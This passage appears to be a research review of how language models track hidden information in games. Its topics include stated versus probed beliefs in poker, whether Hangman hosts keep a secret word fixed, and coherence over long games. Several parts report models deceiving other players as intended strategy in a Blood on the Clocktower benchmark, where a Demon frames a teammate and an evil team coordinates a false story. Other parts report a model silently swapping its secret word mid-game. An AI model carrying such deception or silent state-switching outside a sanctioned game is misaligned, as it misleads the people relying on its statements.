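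Each model faced four opponents: a program that always bets, one trained by playing against itself, one that approximates an equilibrium, and one designed to choose best responses using Bayes' rule. The models played 1,000 hands against each opponent in each game, with ten random seeds, and made about 1.2 million decisions in all. In the main test, they had no memory of earlier hands and ran at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely reply.

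At every decision, the harness prompted the model for a move and then, in a separate call that did not include the move, for its belief. Kingston and colleagues compared the stated beliefs with the equilibrium answer and two simple baselines.

| Model | Distance of stated belief | Distance of uniform guess | Distance of a belief that never updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 | 0.353 | 0.175 |
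| OLMo | 0.283 | 0.349 | 0.180 |
| Mistral | 0.288 | 0.342 | 0.167 |

The models beat uniform guessing but did worse than a baseline belief that never updates. This was also true in the runs with memory, where that baseline reached 0.23.

The comparison with never updating is less damning than it sounds, because that baseline starts with the correct equilibrium belief at a player's first decision in the hand. If the player acts second, that belief already reflects the opener's move. In Kuhn poker, 40,000 of Qwen's 44,167 scored decisions were first decisions. The baseline's average error on the other 4,167 was 0.50, which is enough to explain its overall error of 0.05, so it must have been right on all the first decisions.

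A player who remembered only the deal would do much worse. At equilibrium the opener never bets a queen, so a second player who holds the jack and faces a bet can conclude that the opponent has the king. The even odds implied by the deal would then be off by 0.5. The error is also 0.5 for a player holding the king, and 0.25 for one holding the queen. Against the program that always bets, a second player who ignored the bet would therefore be off by about 0.42 on average.

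Leaving out first decisions makes the comparison fairer. On later decisions, the models' stated beliefs were off from the equilibrium answer by 0.42 to 0.43, about the same as a belief left unchanged since the first decision (0.42 to 0.49). Uniform guesses were off by 0.45 to 0.51. So the models gained little or nothing from the opponent's later moves. For Qwen in Kuhn poker, the stated and unchanged beliefs were both off by 0.50.

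Some answers were wrong under any assumption about the opponent. Leduc has only two cards of each rank, so a player whose card matches the shared card knows that the opponent cannot have that rank. The prompt included this fact and an instruction to give such a rank a probability of zero, but the models sometimes gave it more. Between 5% and 10% of Leduc answers disagreed with the equilibrium answer about which cards were possible, and almost all of these came from this situation.

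When the harness added memory, in the form of a summary and a transcript of recent hands, the average distance between the models' beliefs and the equilibrium answer rose to 0.30 for Qwen, 0.34 for OLMo and 0.36 for Mistral. This is not clear evidence that memory made the models worse at reasoning, because the scored pairings also changed, and a model that learned from the transcript that its opponent always bets would have had good reason to move away from the equilibrium answer.

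### Did the moves fit the stated beliefs?

To test consistency, Kingston and colleagues calculated the value of every legal move under the model's stated belief, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the game. A move counted as consistent if no other move had a higher value.

A random move is often a best response, so the raw percentage means little by itself. In Kuhn poker, which offers two moves at each decision, a random move is a best response half the time. In Liar's Dice, which can offer up to 12, that falls to about 12%. OLMo's moves in Kuhn poker agreed with its beliefs 52% of the time, 2 percentage points above chance. Qwen's moves in Liar's Dice agreed with its beliefs only 44% of the time, but that was 30 points above chance.

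Across all the pairings that could be scored, the models put 39% to 53% of their probability on a best response, against chance levels of 36% to 38%. These averages include pairings in which a model hardly varied its move, where any agreement is a coincidence. In the pairings where the move responded to the situation at more than half of the decisions, the margins over chance were:

- 19 percentage points for Qwen, over 12 pairings
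- 17 points for Mistral, over four pairings
- −4 points for OLMo, over four pairings

A player whose moves always fit its beliefs would score about 62 points above the average chance level. By this measure, Qwen and Mistral showed some consistency, and OLMo showed none.

Near-ties between moves do not explain the low scores. When Kingston and colleagues also accepted moves worth almost as much as the best one, Qwen's overall margin over random play fell from 18 points to 15, because random play passed more often too. The models' moves fit their beliefs no better where those beliefs were more accurate. But a move that doesn't fit the model's beliefs does not always lose much. In Kuhn poker, about 80% of moves were within 0.01 chips of the best available under equilibrium play.

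The 21% match rate that Gao and colleagues found in Werewolf can't be compared with these figures. It counted only a single top-ranked target, but several moves can be best responses to the same belief.

The wording of the two questions could also explain part of the inconsistency. The question about beliefs told the model to assume an opponent that nobody can exploit, while the question about moves did not describe the opponent. A model with the queen might call a bet because it expects an ordinary opponent to bluff often, then give a 90% probability that the opponent holds the king when told to assume one that nobody can exploit. Both answers would be reasonable, but the test would count them as inconsistent. Kingston and colleagues consider this the main alternative explanation and plan to repeat the test with matching prompts.

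### Legal moves that ignore the cards

All three models made only legal moves in these runs, so the harness never had to play a fallback move. But in some pairings, a model made the same move whatever it was shown.

Kingston and colleagues looked for such cases by grouping decisions in which a model had the same seat and the same legal moves but saw different prompts. They called the decisions in a group state-blind if the model made the same move in all of them. The three models, five games and four opponents gave 60 combinations. In 14, the model never saw two different situations that could be compared. In another eight, the equilibrium strategy's most likely move never varied either, so a constant move did not indicate a problem.

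That left 38 informative combinations. In 10 of them, the model's move never changed with the situation. In 8, it changed in every group, and the other 20 were mixed.

OLMo accounted for five of the ten, including all four opponents in Kuhn poker. It therefore responded to a bet the same way whether it held a king, which cannot lose, or a jack, which cannot win. Mistral accounted for four, all in Leduc, and Qwen for one in Goofspiel. Mistral kept the same action at all 177 Leduc decisions compared when the harness reversed the list of options, so it was not simply choosing by position.

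These results depended heavily on temperature. At 0.2, which adds a little randomness, OLMo's share of state-blind decisions in Kuhn poker fell from 100% to zero. Across all the combinations that could be compared, including those in which the equilibrium move was constant, the number that were completely state-blind fell from 16 of 46 to 5 of 50. Some of the drop could be random variation rather than attention to the cards, because a few different replies are enough to break a pattern of identical moves. Belief errors barely changed, at 0.25 to 0.30.

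The prompt mattered just as much. With an earlier version, Mistral was completely state-blind in Kuhn poker and OLMo's share was at most 37%. The newer version reversed the two models' results. State-blindness in this test therefore depends on the prompt and temperature as well as the model, so a ranking of the models by it could easily change. The results still show that a model can make only legal moves without using its cards.

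### Beliefs inside the model

A model's stated belief may be less accurate than the information it has. In May 2026, Sobotka and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B by examining their activations, the numbers a neural network computes while processing a prompt.

They used three kinds of game. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time and score points according to a table, and the model has to work out how often its opponent plays each letter. The second was a larger version of Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and three rounds of betting. The third was The Chameleon, in which all players but one know a secret word. Every player gives a one-word clue, and they then vote on who does not know the secret word.

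For each hidden fact, the researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the fact from the activations just before the model chooses its move. They tested the probes on games not used for training and compared the predictions with the model's answers when asked directly. The probes were more accurate on four of the five facts: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of the points game, the opponent's card in poker, and the chameleon's identity. The models' answers were more accurate only on the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the activations.

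Sobotka and colleagues call this difference the observation–belief gap. The probes were trained on many games labeled with the correct answers, while the models had to answer without such training, so a probe might do some of the inference itself. To test this, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt. It nearly matched the probe on the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past moves. But it did no better than chance on the equilibrium or on which of two types the opponent was. The probe did clearly better on both, so Llama must have done part of that calculation. The test covered only Llama in the points games, so the poker probe may be accurate partly because it learned how these models usually bet.

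The internal beliefs also became less accurate when the opponents' behavior was more complex. When the prompt described two types of opponent by how often they played A, probes on the two larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type had different habits in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### From belief to action

To see how well the models used this information, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what the models would have earned in the points games by choosing the best response to the belief decoded by the probe. Playing this way would have raised their expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's own moves took it only 34% of the way from the random payoff to the optimal one, and acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

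The 95% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem because it counts every gain, however small. A model that gives even a 1% chance to the worse move would earn slightly more by always choosing the better one. But the researchers reached the same conclusion when they considered only the model's most likely move.

The payoffs in these games were also independent random numbers, so each of the two moves had a one-in-four chance of being better against both A and B, and in half of the games one move was better whatever the opponent did. A model that chose the worse move in such a game failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believed about the opponent. The gap therefore includes these simpler mistakes as well as failures to use a belief.

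One of those simpler mistakes was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best response, but gave B much lower and more variable probabilities when B was best. The preference for A persisted even when the prompt listed B first.

The researchers also pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a particular belief. In about 70% of trials in the points games, this moved the model's choices towards those it made when the belief was true, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was close to 50%. Either the models make little use of these beliefs, or the probe captures only part of what guides their moves. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves much more, but did not consistently improve their payoffs.

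### Beliefs that drift

Under Bayes' rule, the same piece of evidence changes the odds by the same factor whenever it arrives. In one of the prompts from Sobotka and colleagues, one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%. Each A therefore multiplies the odds of the second type by

0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25.

From even odds, one A raises the probability of the second type to 69%, and two raise it to 84%. An A in round 12 should multiply the odds by 2.25, just as it does in round 2.

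The researchers measured the correlation between the actual changes in log-odds and the correct ones. For internal beliefs, it fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the points games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in the early rounds of the points games, but too little in later rounds. For example, if the log-odds moved only half as far as they should, an A would multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.25. The models' stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than their internal beliefs from the start, and also got worse.

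These games were short and the prompt included the whole history, so the models could still see every earlier move. But they may not have used all of those moves equally. In round 15, a probe could learn to read the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activations much more easily than the moves in between.

Outsiders cannot access closed models' activations, so Sobotka and colleagues could test only the beliefs these models stated. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, usually stated much more accurate beliefs. Their updating also got worse over time, but more slowly, and they showed little preference for particular letters.

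GPT-5.4 mini, tested without such reasoning, would have gained by following its own stated belief in only 8.5% of games with two possible moves, a much lower share than for the open models. With three possible moves, the figure rose to 28.1%, so a small increase in complexity brought back much of the problem. No published version of these tests covers GPT-6 or the other models released in autumn 2026.

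### Good moves without good beliefs

A player can also make the right move without knowing its opponent's strategy. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined repeated games in which players cooperate or defect. Against an opponent that chose at random, a model identified the opponent's strategy correctly 26% of the time but chose the best action with 87% probability. The best reply to random play is to defect, which the model already preferred when uncertain. In most of the games, though, accurate beliefs were associated with better moves.

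*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested models' beliefs in a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On each turn, the model gave a move and its probabilities for where that piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures in which it gave the captured piece at least a 50% chance of being royal, but only one of those pieces was. If its probabilities had been accurate, about 31 or more would have been royal.

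Some of that failure comes from scoring only captures, since an easily captured piece is less likely to be the royal one. But when Joshi scored every turn after the opening, the model's probabilities were still worse than an even spread over all the opponent's pieces. Even a program with access to the game's internal state did not reliably beat the even spread, so the model could not have been expected to find the piece, but it also had no grounds for confidence. Stronger models did better, though in much smaller samples. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, was right in four of eight confident captures.

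In one game, Flash-Lite assigned a 70% probability to the opponent's royal piece being on one square, 20% to a second square, and no probability to a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the royal one.

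## Can a model keep its own secret fixed?

In most of the games covered so far, the engine deals the cards or assigns the roles and keeps a record of them. In a few games, the model has to create the hidden state itself. When it hosts Hangman, for example, it chooses a word that no engine stores, and the player guesses one letter at a time. After each guess, the model reports whether the letter is in the word and fills in its positions on a row of blanks.

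Between turns, a language model retains only the text that the software feeds back to it. When hosting Hangman, it may pick a word in its private reasoning, but many chat systems have discarded that reasoning after each reply. If the word never appeared in the reply, the model has no record of its choice. Models playing Hanabi did have notes in their input, though they sometimes copied them incorrectly.

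In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) describe a model changing its secret word during a game in November 2025. They asked Gemini 3, in Google's chat app, to host the game. The app's summary of the model's reasoning showed that it had chosen "galaxy", and the model drew six blanks. When the player guessed A, the model answered that the word had none, and the new reasoning summary gave the word as "jungle".

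GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude's app also played as if they had a word, then said they had none stored. Those answers are weak evidence, because the question urged the models to admit it if they could not see the word in the conversation. Gemini's two summaries are stronger evidence.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) described the problem using Twenty Questions, in which a player asks yes/no questions to identify an object the host has chosen. A chatbot playing the host does not commit to an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot generates one that fits its earlier answers, and it might name a different one if asked again.

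A host can produce a flawless transcript without choosing a word in advance, as long as at least one word still fits everything it has said. This gets harder as the answers accumulate. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that models will eventually contradict themselves, for instance by agreeing that an object is heavier than an elephant and later that it is lighter than a cat.

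### Two words that fit the same transcript

Baldelli and colleagues argue that the problem is unavoidable for any agent that sees only the public conversation. They write the history after *t* rounds as

*H*ₜ = (*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ),

where each *x* is a message from the player and each *y* is the agent's reply. The probabilities of the agent's next reply depend only on this history and the player's new message. For any secret *s*, the rules of the game determine the correct reply.

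They define two properties that a good host should have:

- **Hidden-state consistency:** for some fixed secret *s*, every reply is the correct one for *s*.
- **Public underdetermination:** until the rules of the game settle the answer, at least one other secret also fits the transcript.

Their theorem states that no agent restricted to the public conversation can guarantee both. An example shows how the proof works:

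1. The player has guessed A and E, and the board shows "_ a _ e". Both "cake" and "game" fit.
2. The player asks for an M. The correct answer is no if the word is "cake" and yes if it is "game".
3. The agent sees the same transcript in both cases, so it says yes with the same probability *p* in both.
4. It is right with probability *p* if the word is "game" and 1 − *p* if the word is "cake". These cannot both equal 1.

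Answering at random does not help, because it only changes *p*. The agent could write the word in the conversation, but then the player would see it.

### A host that always picks "planet"

A host that uses the word "planet" in every game is a counterexample to the theorem as worded. It needs no memory, because a fixed rule gives it the word on every turn. All its replies are correct for "planet", so it has hidden-state consistency. After the player guesses A, the board shows "_ _ a _ _ _", which also fits "branch" and "travel", so the host has public underdetermination too.

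The proof assumes that either of two words could be the secret behind the same transcript, but for this host, "branch" could never have been the secret. The definition of hidden-state consistency is too weak for the proof because it only requires the replies to fit *some* fixed secret. The proof needs the replies to fit the secret the agent chose, and it needs the agent to have been able to choose another secret and produce the same transcript.

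A corrected version is easy to state. Suppose that, given the transcript, the word is "game" with probability *q* and otherwise "cake". An agent that sees only the transcript can answer the question about M correctly with probability at most

max(*q*, 1 − *q*),

which is below 1 unless one of the words is impossible. The "planet" host escapes this limit because its *q* is always 0 or 1. The price is that anyone who has played it before knows the word.

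A host could also vary its word without storing it by using a fixed rule to derive the word from the player's opening message. Or it could record the word in encoded form in the visible conversation, which *Role-Play with Large Language Models* suggests as an alternative to a hidden monologue. Anyone who can decode the record can tell what the word is, but the game still works if the player can't.

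When challenged, Gemini 3 proposed a version of this in which it would print a hash of the word, a code that is easy to compute from the word but hard to reverse. The player could then check the word at the end. But the host could not read the word back from the hash. It would have to try words until one produced the same code, and the player could do that too.

### Forking the conversation

A model that makes up its secret as it goes can still give consistent answers within a single transcript, so Baldelli and colleagues compared several continuations of the same game. A simple program played against the model for four turns, which in the printed examples were the opening message and three guesses. The researchers then copied the conversation into separate branches. In one, the player asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, the player asked whether the secret was a particular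 word and told the model to answer only yes or no.

The five candidates were the revealed word and four others that fit the board. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the rest, and had not already given the word away. It could not coordinate its answers across branches, because no branch contained the questions asked in the others.

They tested four open models on Hangman and on a medical role-play, with 50 runs per condition. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

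| Task and type of agent | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, ordinary chat | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, all reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, model decides when to rewrite its memory | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Hangman, memory rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Medical, ordinary chat | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Medical, all reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
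| Medical, model decides when to rewrite its memory | 46 | 50 | 14 | 26 |
| Medical, memory rewritten every turn | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

The ordinary chat agents did about as well at Hangman as a guesser could. A model that says yes to each candidate independently with probability *r* passes with probability *r*(1 − *r*)⁴, which is highest when *r* is 1/5, at about 8%. A score of 12% is six passes in 50 runs, which such a guesser could easily get by luck.

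The agents with private memory kept a short note with sections for goals, facts and current observations. In the most successful version, the software called the model again after every reply, gave it the old note, the conversation and the reasoning from that turn, and had it write a complete new note. The model saw the new note on its next turn, but the player did not.

With the secret word in the prompt, the model mostly just has to read it to pass, so the low scores are more informative than the high ones. Qwen3 32B passed only 12% of Hangman runs when it had to decide whether to update the note, against 92% when the software forced an update. Patching the note could also be less reliable than rewriting it in full. GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 76% to 30% with patches.

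The rewritten note scored higher than keeping all the reasoning in five of the eight comparisons, although Baldelli and colleagues call keeping all the reasoning an upper bound. The note was typically under 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), about a tenth the length of the accumulated reasoning.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Baldelli and colleagues repeated the Hangman test on GPT-OSS 120B with forks after two, four, six and eight turns. With all the reasoning kept, the model scored 94% to 100%, compared with 82% after four turns in the main test. The large gap between ordinary chat and private memory remained at every fork.

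Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve information from the conversation, scored between 0% and 14% in Hangman. One of them, Mem0, saved facts such as the player's wish to guess the letter H, but it could not save the secret because the secret never appeared in the conversation.

The medical results are less clear-cut. GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of medical runs in ordinary chat and 50% with Mem0, far above what guessing would produce, although neither setup stored the secret. The model probably kept choosing the same disease. Baldelli and colleagues report that it strongly preferred sarcoidosis, an inflammatory condition. This would make it a real but imperfect example of the "planet" host.

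The same model chose "planet" most often as its Hangman word, but its Hangman scores were still low. Choosing the same word often helps only if the model also rejects the other candidates. Comparing pass rates for common and rarer secrets would show how much this habit contributed.

### Four ways to fail

Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", the model reveals "cake", and the other candidates are "game", "lake", "name" and "date". Baldelli and colleagues sort the failures into four types.

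| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | It writes "cake" in the conversation before the player asks for the word |
| Over-confirmation | It says yes to "cake" and also to at least one other word |
| State substitution | It says no to "cake" and yes to another word |
| All denial | It says no to all five words |

In ordinary Hangman chat, GPT-OSS 120B mostly failed by confirming too many guesses. In a real game, it might therefore accept the player's first plausible guess at the whole word, whatever it was. GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected every guess, especially in the medical task.

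Baldelli and colleagues interpret denial as a preference for rejecting every candidate over inventing a secret. Denial is also a reasonable guess for a model with no record of its secret. If 40 words fit the board equally well, each has a 1 in 40 chance of being the secret, so "no" is nearly always the better answer. But if the model rejects every guess, the player can never win by naming the word.

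State substitution looks most like an ordinary change of mind. The model settles on "cake" in one branch and "game" in another.

A model that leaks its secret may still keep track of it, but the test counts every leak as a failure, even if all the later answers are consistent.

### The patient who gives away the diagnosis

In the medical task, the model plays a patient with a hidden condition, and a program acting as a trainee doctor asks about symptoms. Qwen3 32B passed 18% of these runs when its memory was rewritten every turn, and no more than 20% with any form of private memory. It passed only 16% when it kept all its reasoning, so a lack of storage cannot be the main cause of its failures.

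Baldelli and colleagues found that the model often leaked the diagnosis. They suggest that safety training made it favour openness and helpfulness over the rules of the game, but they did not test this. Their suggestion also does not easily explain why the same model kept its secret in 92% of Hangman runs.

The prompt may have contributed to the leaks. It first calls the model "the attending physician", then describes it as the "host/patient". It also invites the model to add a running summary to each answer. A physician summarising a case would normally mention the likely diagnosis, while a Hangman host has no such reason to mention the secret word. Rerunning the test with the model cast only as the patient, and without the summaries, would show whether the leaks came from the instructions.

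Another weakness of the task is that a disease does not determine its symptoms as strictly as a word determines its letters. A patient with sarcoidosis, for example, may or may not have a cough. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem in its version of Twenty Questions by giving the model a list of words and their attributes. The model must answer from the list even where it contradicts common sense, so software can check every reply.

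### Which systems still discard reasoning?

The impossibility argument matters most for systems that discard reasoning between turns, which have become less common since late 2025. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* described such a system when GPT-5.5 was the company's main model, but OpenAI changed the default with GPT-5.6.

Other companies have made similar changes. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists the Claude models that keep earlier reasoning, Google's *Thought Signatures* dates the feature's introduction to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Moonshot AI's *Thinking Models* covers the company's Kimi models.

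| Company | Uses earlier reasoning by default | Does not by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Models before GPT-5.6 |
| Anthropic | Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models |
| Google | Gemini from 3.5 Flash | Earlier Gemini models |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 and K2.7 Code | Kimi K2.6 (optional) and K2.5 (unavailable) |

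All three models that Baldelli and colleagues tried in chat apps belong in the right-hand column. OpenAI's guide lists no default setting for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, but each reply from the interface includes the setting the model used.

These defaults apply to the interfaces that developers use to connect their programs to a model. The companies generally return the reasoning in encrypted form or store a copy, and the harness has to send it back or link to it on the next turn. If the harness saves only the visible messages, even the newest model has no record of its secret word. Switching to another model partway through the game can also lose the record, because many models cannot read one another's reasoning.

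Less is public about the chat apps. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* says that Claude.ai handles the stored reasoning for its users, which suggests but does not guarantee that the app keeps it. The guides from OpenAI and Google do not describe how ChatGPT and the Gemini app handle it.

Keeping the model's reasoning helps only if the model chose a word while reasoning. Under Anthropic's adaptive setting, Claude can skip reasoning on simple requests such as "think of a word." Baldelli and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 produced no reasoning in their Hangman game, so it may have drawn five blanks without having chosen a word.

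Some evidence suggests that retained reasoning helps in other interactive tasks. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and compressed long conversations. The gain is only weak evidence that retained reasoning would help in Hangman, because the test does not require the model to keep a secret and the harness changed in two ways.

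OpenAI's interface would allow a much better controlled experiment because it has a setting that controls whether GPT-5.6 receives its reasoning from earlier turns. Researchers could run the forking test once with that reasoning and once without it, keeping everything else the same.

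## Does play stay coherent over a long game?

A Hangman host has to keep one word fixed for a few minutes. In a game of dozens or hundreds of turns, a player must also carry out plans, watch rivals and sometimes maintain lies. Play has long-horizon coherence if all of this is still consistent late in the game. Anyone with a full record of the game can test for it in four ways.

| Condition | What to look for in the record | Example of a failure |
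|---|---|---|
| Facts stay the same until something changes them | Statements or moves that conflict with earlier events | A doctor in Mafia tries to protect a player who died two nights ago |
| Plans survive, or change for a reason | A stated plan that the player drops although nothing happened to make it worse | A player plans a second city, then never mentions it again |
| Lies stay compatible | Claims that could not all be true together | A werewolf posing as the seer names two players it supposedly checked on the same night |
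| Errors do not become more frequent | The error rate at early and late turns of the same games | Illegal attempts rise from one move in 100 to one in five |

A test of lies should count only contradictions that the player never acknowledges, because players may openly withdraw a claim that has stopped working. None of the four tests measures skill.

### How coherence is lost

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes games of the strategy game Civilization VI that can last more than 300 turns and involve thousands of requests to the game software. When a game's history outgrows the window, the software running the model has to cut or summarise it. A summary may leave out a detail that seemed unimportant, such as who first accused whom, and the model cannot recover it when it later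 matters.

Notes can also introduce errors. If a model writes down something false on turn 10, it may treat it as fact on turn 11 and build on it. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report on a competition for game-playing agents at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes one team that added a memory and deduction layer to its agent without training the model to use it. The agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. The organisers suggest that models without such training write unreliable summaries.

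Late positions can also be harder to play, even for a model that remembers the whole game. A Diplomacy player with ten units has more orders to get right than one with three. Poker is unusual because every hand starts with a new deal, so the model can forget the old cards without harm.

A model can lose track even in a short game. Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf, was one of the competition's games, and 444 of its 882 final-stage games (50.3%) contained at least one error. The organisers list 399 invalid moves and 45 attempts to protect players who were already out, and they attribute both to an outdated picture of the game. Only the protection attempts are direct evidence of that, since a move can be invalid for many other reasons. A few agents also made an unusually large share of the errors.

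In the 45 attempts to protect a dead player, the news of the death was probably still in the model's context. Players took an average of 5.4 turns, and the record of what each one saw and wrote averaged only about 3,400 tokens, too few to fill the context window.

### A race between two AI companies

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues tested separately whether a model knew a game's rules and whether it could keep track of the score. In their game, two companies race to develop AI. Each round, both secretly choose Safe, which adds 1 to their progress, or Unsafe, which adds 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points in that round. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earns 2.4 points and Safe earns 1.0; against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earns 2.0 and Safe earns 0.6.

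The race lasts at least five rounds. It then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, including the fifth, so it lasts nine on average. The company that is ahead wins 100 points, or the two split them if they are level. But a winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is

maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds / all rounds),

where the maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race. The loser keeps its earlier points and faces no such risk.

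Suppose the maximum risk is 60% and a company has chosen Unsafe in three of the first five rounds. Its progress is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5, and its risk is 0.6 × 3/5 = 36%. Calculating these values from the history is state reconstruction. Calculating how the next choice changes them is a state transition. If the company chooses Unsafe again, its progress rises to 8 and its risk to 0.6 × 4/6 = 40%.

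Pham and colleagues wrote 41 basic questions about the game and collected 685 answers to different versions of them from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| What the question tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall of the rules | 97.4% |
| Scoring at the end of the race | 53.3% |
| State reconstruction | 37.0% |
| State transition | 22.2% |
| Expected payoff | 16.7% |
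| All questions together | 59.1% |

The model followed the required one-line format in only 32.1% of its answers, although a lenient parser could extract a value from every one.

Arithmetic caused some of the errors. The model answered 52.1% of questions correctly without help and 75.6% when the prompt showed a verified calculator result. Wording mattered less. In 41 pairs of questions that differed only in phrasing, the model changed its answer in 12, but switched between right and wrong in only three, all about the state or the final score. Reversing the order of the options made no difference in seven pairs. In a related experiment that replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, accuracy was lower still, at 12.5% for updating the state and 17.2% for final scoring.

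These were separate questions, so the low scores do not come from a decline in performance over a long game. The model often failed at a single update. If it had to keep score itself, and each update independently had a 22.2% chance of being right, its record would be correct after two rounds only about 5% of the time.

In the actual races, the game engine kept the score and the harness put the current state in every prompt. A model's arithmetic mistakes never entered the record, so a race could look orderly even if the model could not have reconstructed how its position came about. Mistakes could still affect its choices, and each choice changed the situation in the next round. In a separate comparison, Pham and colleagues ran 30 races with the usual prompt and 30 with a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice. Only 3.3% of first-round choices differed between matching races,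 but over whole races the share of Unsafe choices was 52.0% without the card and 60.8% with it. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the effect is unclear.

The audit covers one small, old model. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also played the race but were not audited, so the audit doesn't show how well they kept track of the game.

### Lying for a whole game of Clocktower

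Much stronger models can keep up a deception over several rounds. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the results of a tournament of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate game similar to Werewolf. The good team tries to execute the Demon, who leads the evil team and secretly kills a player each night. As in Werewolf, only the evil players know at the start who is on which side. Most players have a special power, and some powers produce misleading information.

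Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ranked the models by their results in 386 games. In each, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Elo ratings turn a gap in points into an expected score, here

1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) ≈ 92%.

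In one game, Astra played evil against a good team of Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who the evil players might be. One of its teammates, the Baron, whose power did not depend on staying alive, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The Demon did so, and the good team executed the Baron. Later the Undertaker, a good player who could learn the identity of someone the town had executed, confirmed that the executed player was the Baron and concluded that the Demon's claim was true. The Demon became the most trusted player in the game and kept killing until evil won.

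This lie lasted for most of the game, but it was easy to maintain. The Demon had lied only about its own role and how it knew about the Baron. The accusation was true, so later evidence about the Baron could only support it. If the Demon had accused an innocent player, it might have needed a new lie every time someone checked its claim.

In another game, which required more planning, Claude Opus 5.5 was playing evil against Claude Opus 4.6, and the good team had correctly identified the Demon. If the Demon died, one of the other evil players would become the new Demon. That player joined the calls for the execution and proposed that, if the game continued afterwards, the town should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. The claim was true, and executing the Saint makes the good team lose immediately. The Saint accepted the deal, and the Demon used its last words to support it.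 The evil team had prepared a false explanation of why the game would continue, and two of its players told the same story.

Patel chose these games as examples of impressive play, so they do not show how often models play that well. He also saw limits in the models' long-term strategy and reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group, found a related limit when it had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game Earthborne Rangers 30 times each. The models' scores did not improve with repetition and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21. A model can evidently follow a plan within a game without learning from one game to the next.

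### What a win rate leaves out

Patel takes the rise in ratings as a sign that models have become better at long-term coherence, coordination and strategy. That is plausible, but the ratings don't measure these skills separately. Whether a lying model wins depends not only on how consistent its lies are, but also on whether other players notice its contradictions and whether a teammate exposes it.

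The rating also combines results from the good and evil teams. According to *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the tournament, OpenAI's models led because of their play on the good team, where they were more sceptical of isolated evidence. On the evil team, they were nearly level with Anthropic's. If so, Astra's 430-point lead is mostly evidence that it detects lies better, and much weaker evidence that it lies more consistently.

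In Secret Mafia, some agents probably ranked highly because their opponents made errors. Gao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their Werewolf games. They argue that a final win rate doesn't show whether a result came from weak inference, poor strategy, a sensible decision to ignore advice, or a software failure, and they recommend examining the whole course of each game.

The Clocktower games could be used to check how often players contradict themselves. Blanco reports that 538 of them can be replayed with every player's reasoning. A researcher could list everything a player claimed about its role and information, then have a program search for an assignment of roles that makes all the claims true. If none exists, the player has contradicted itself. The same search could cover a whole evil team, whose members sometimes have to support one another's stories. Dividing the number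 of contradictions by the number of claims would give a measure of consistency that does not depend on who won.

### A hundred turns without noticing France

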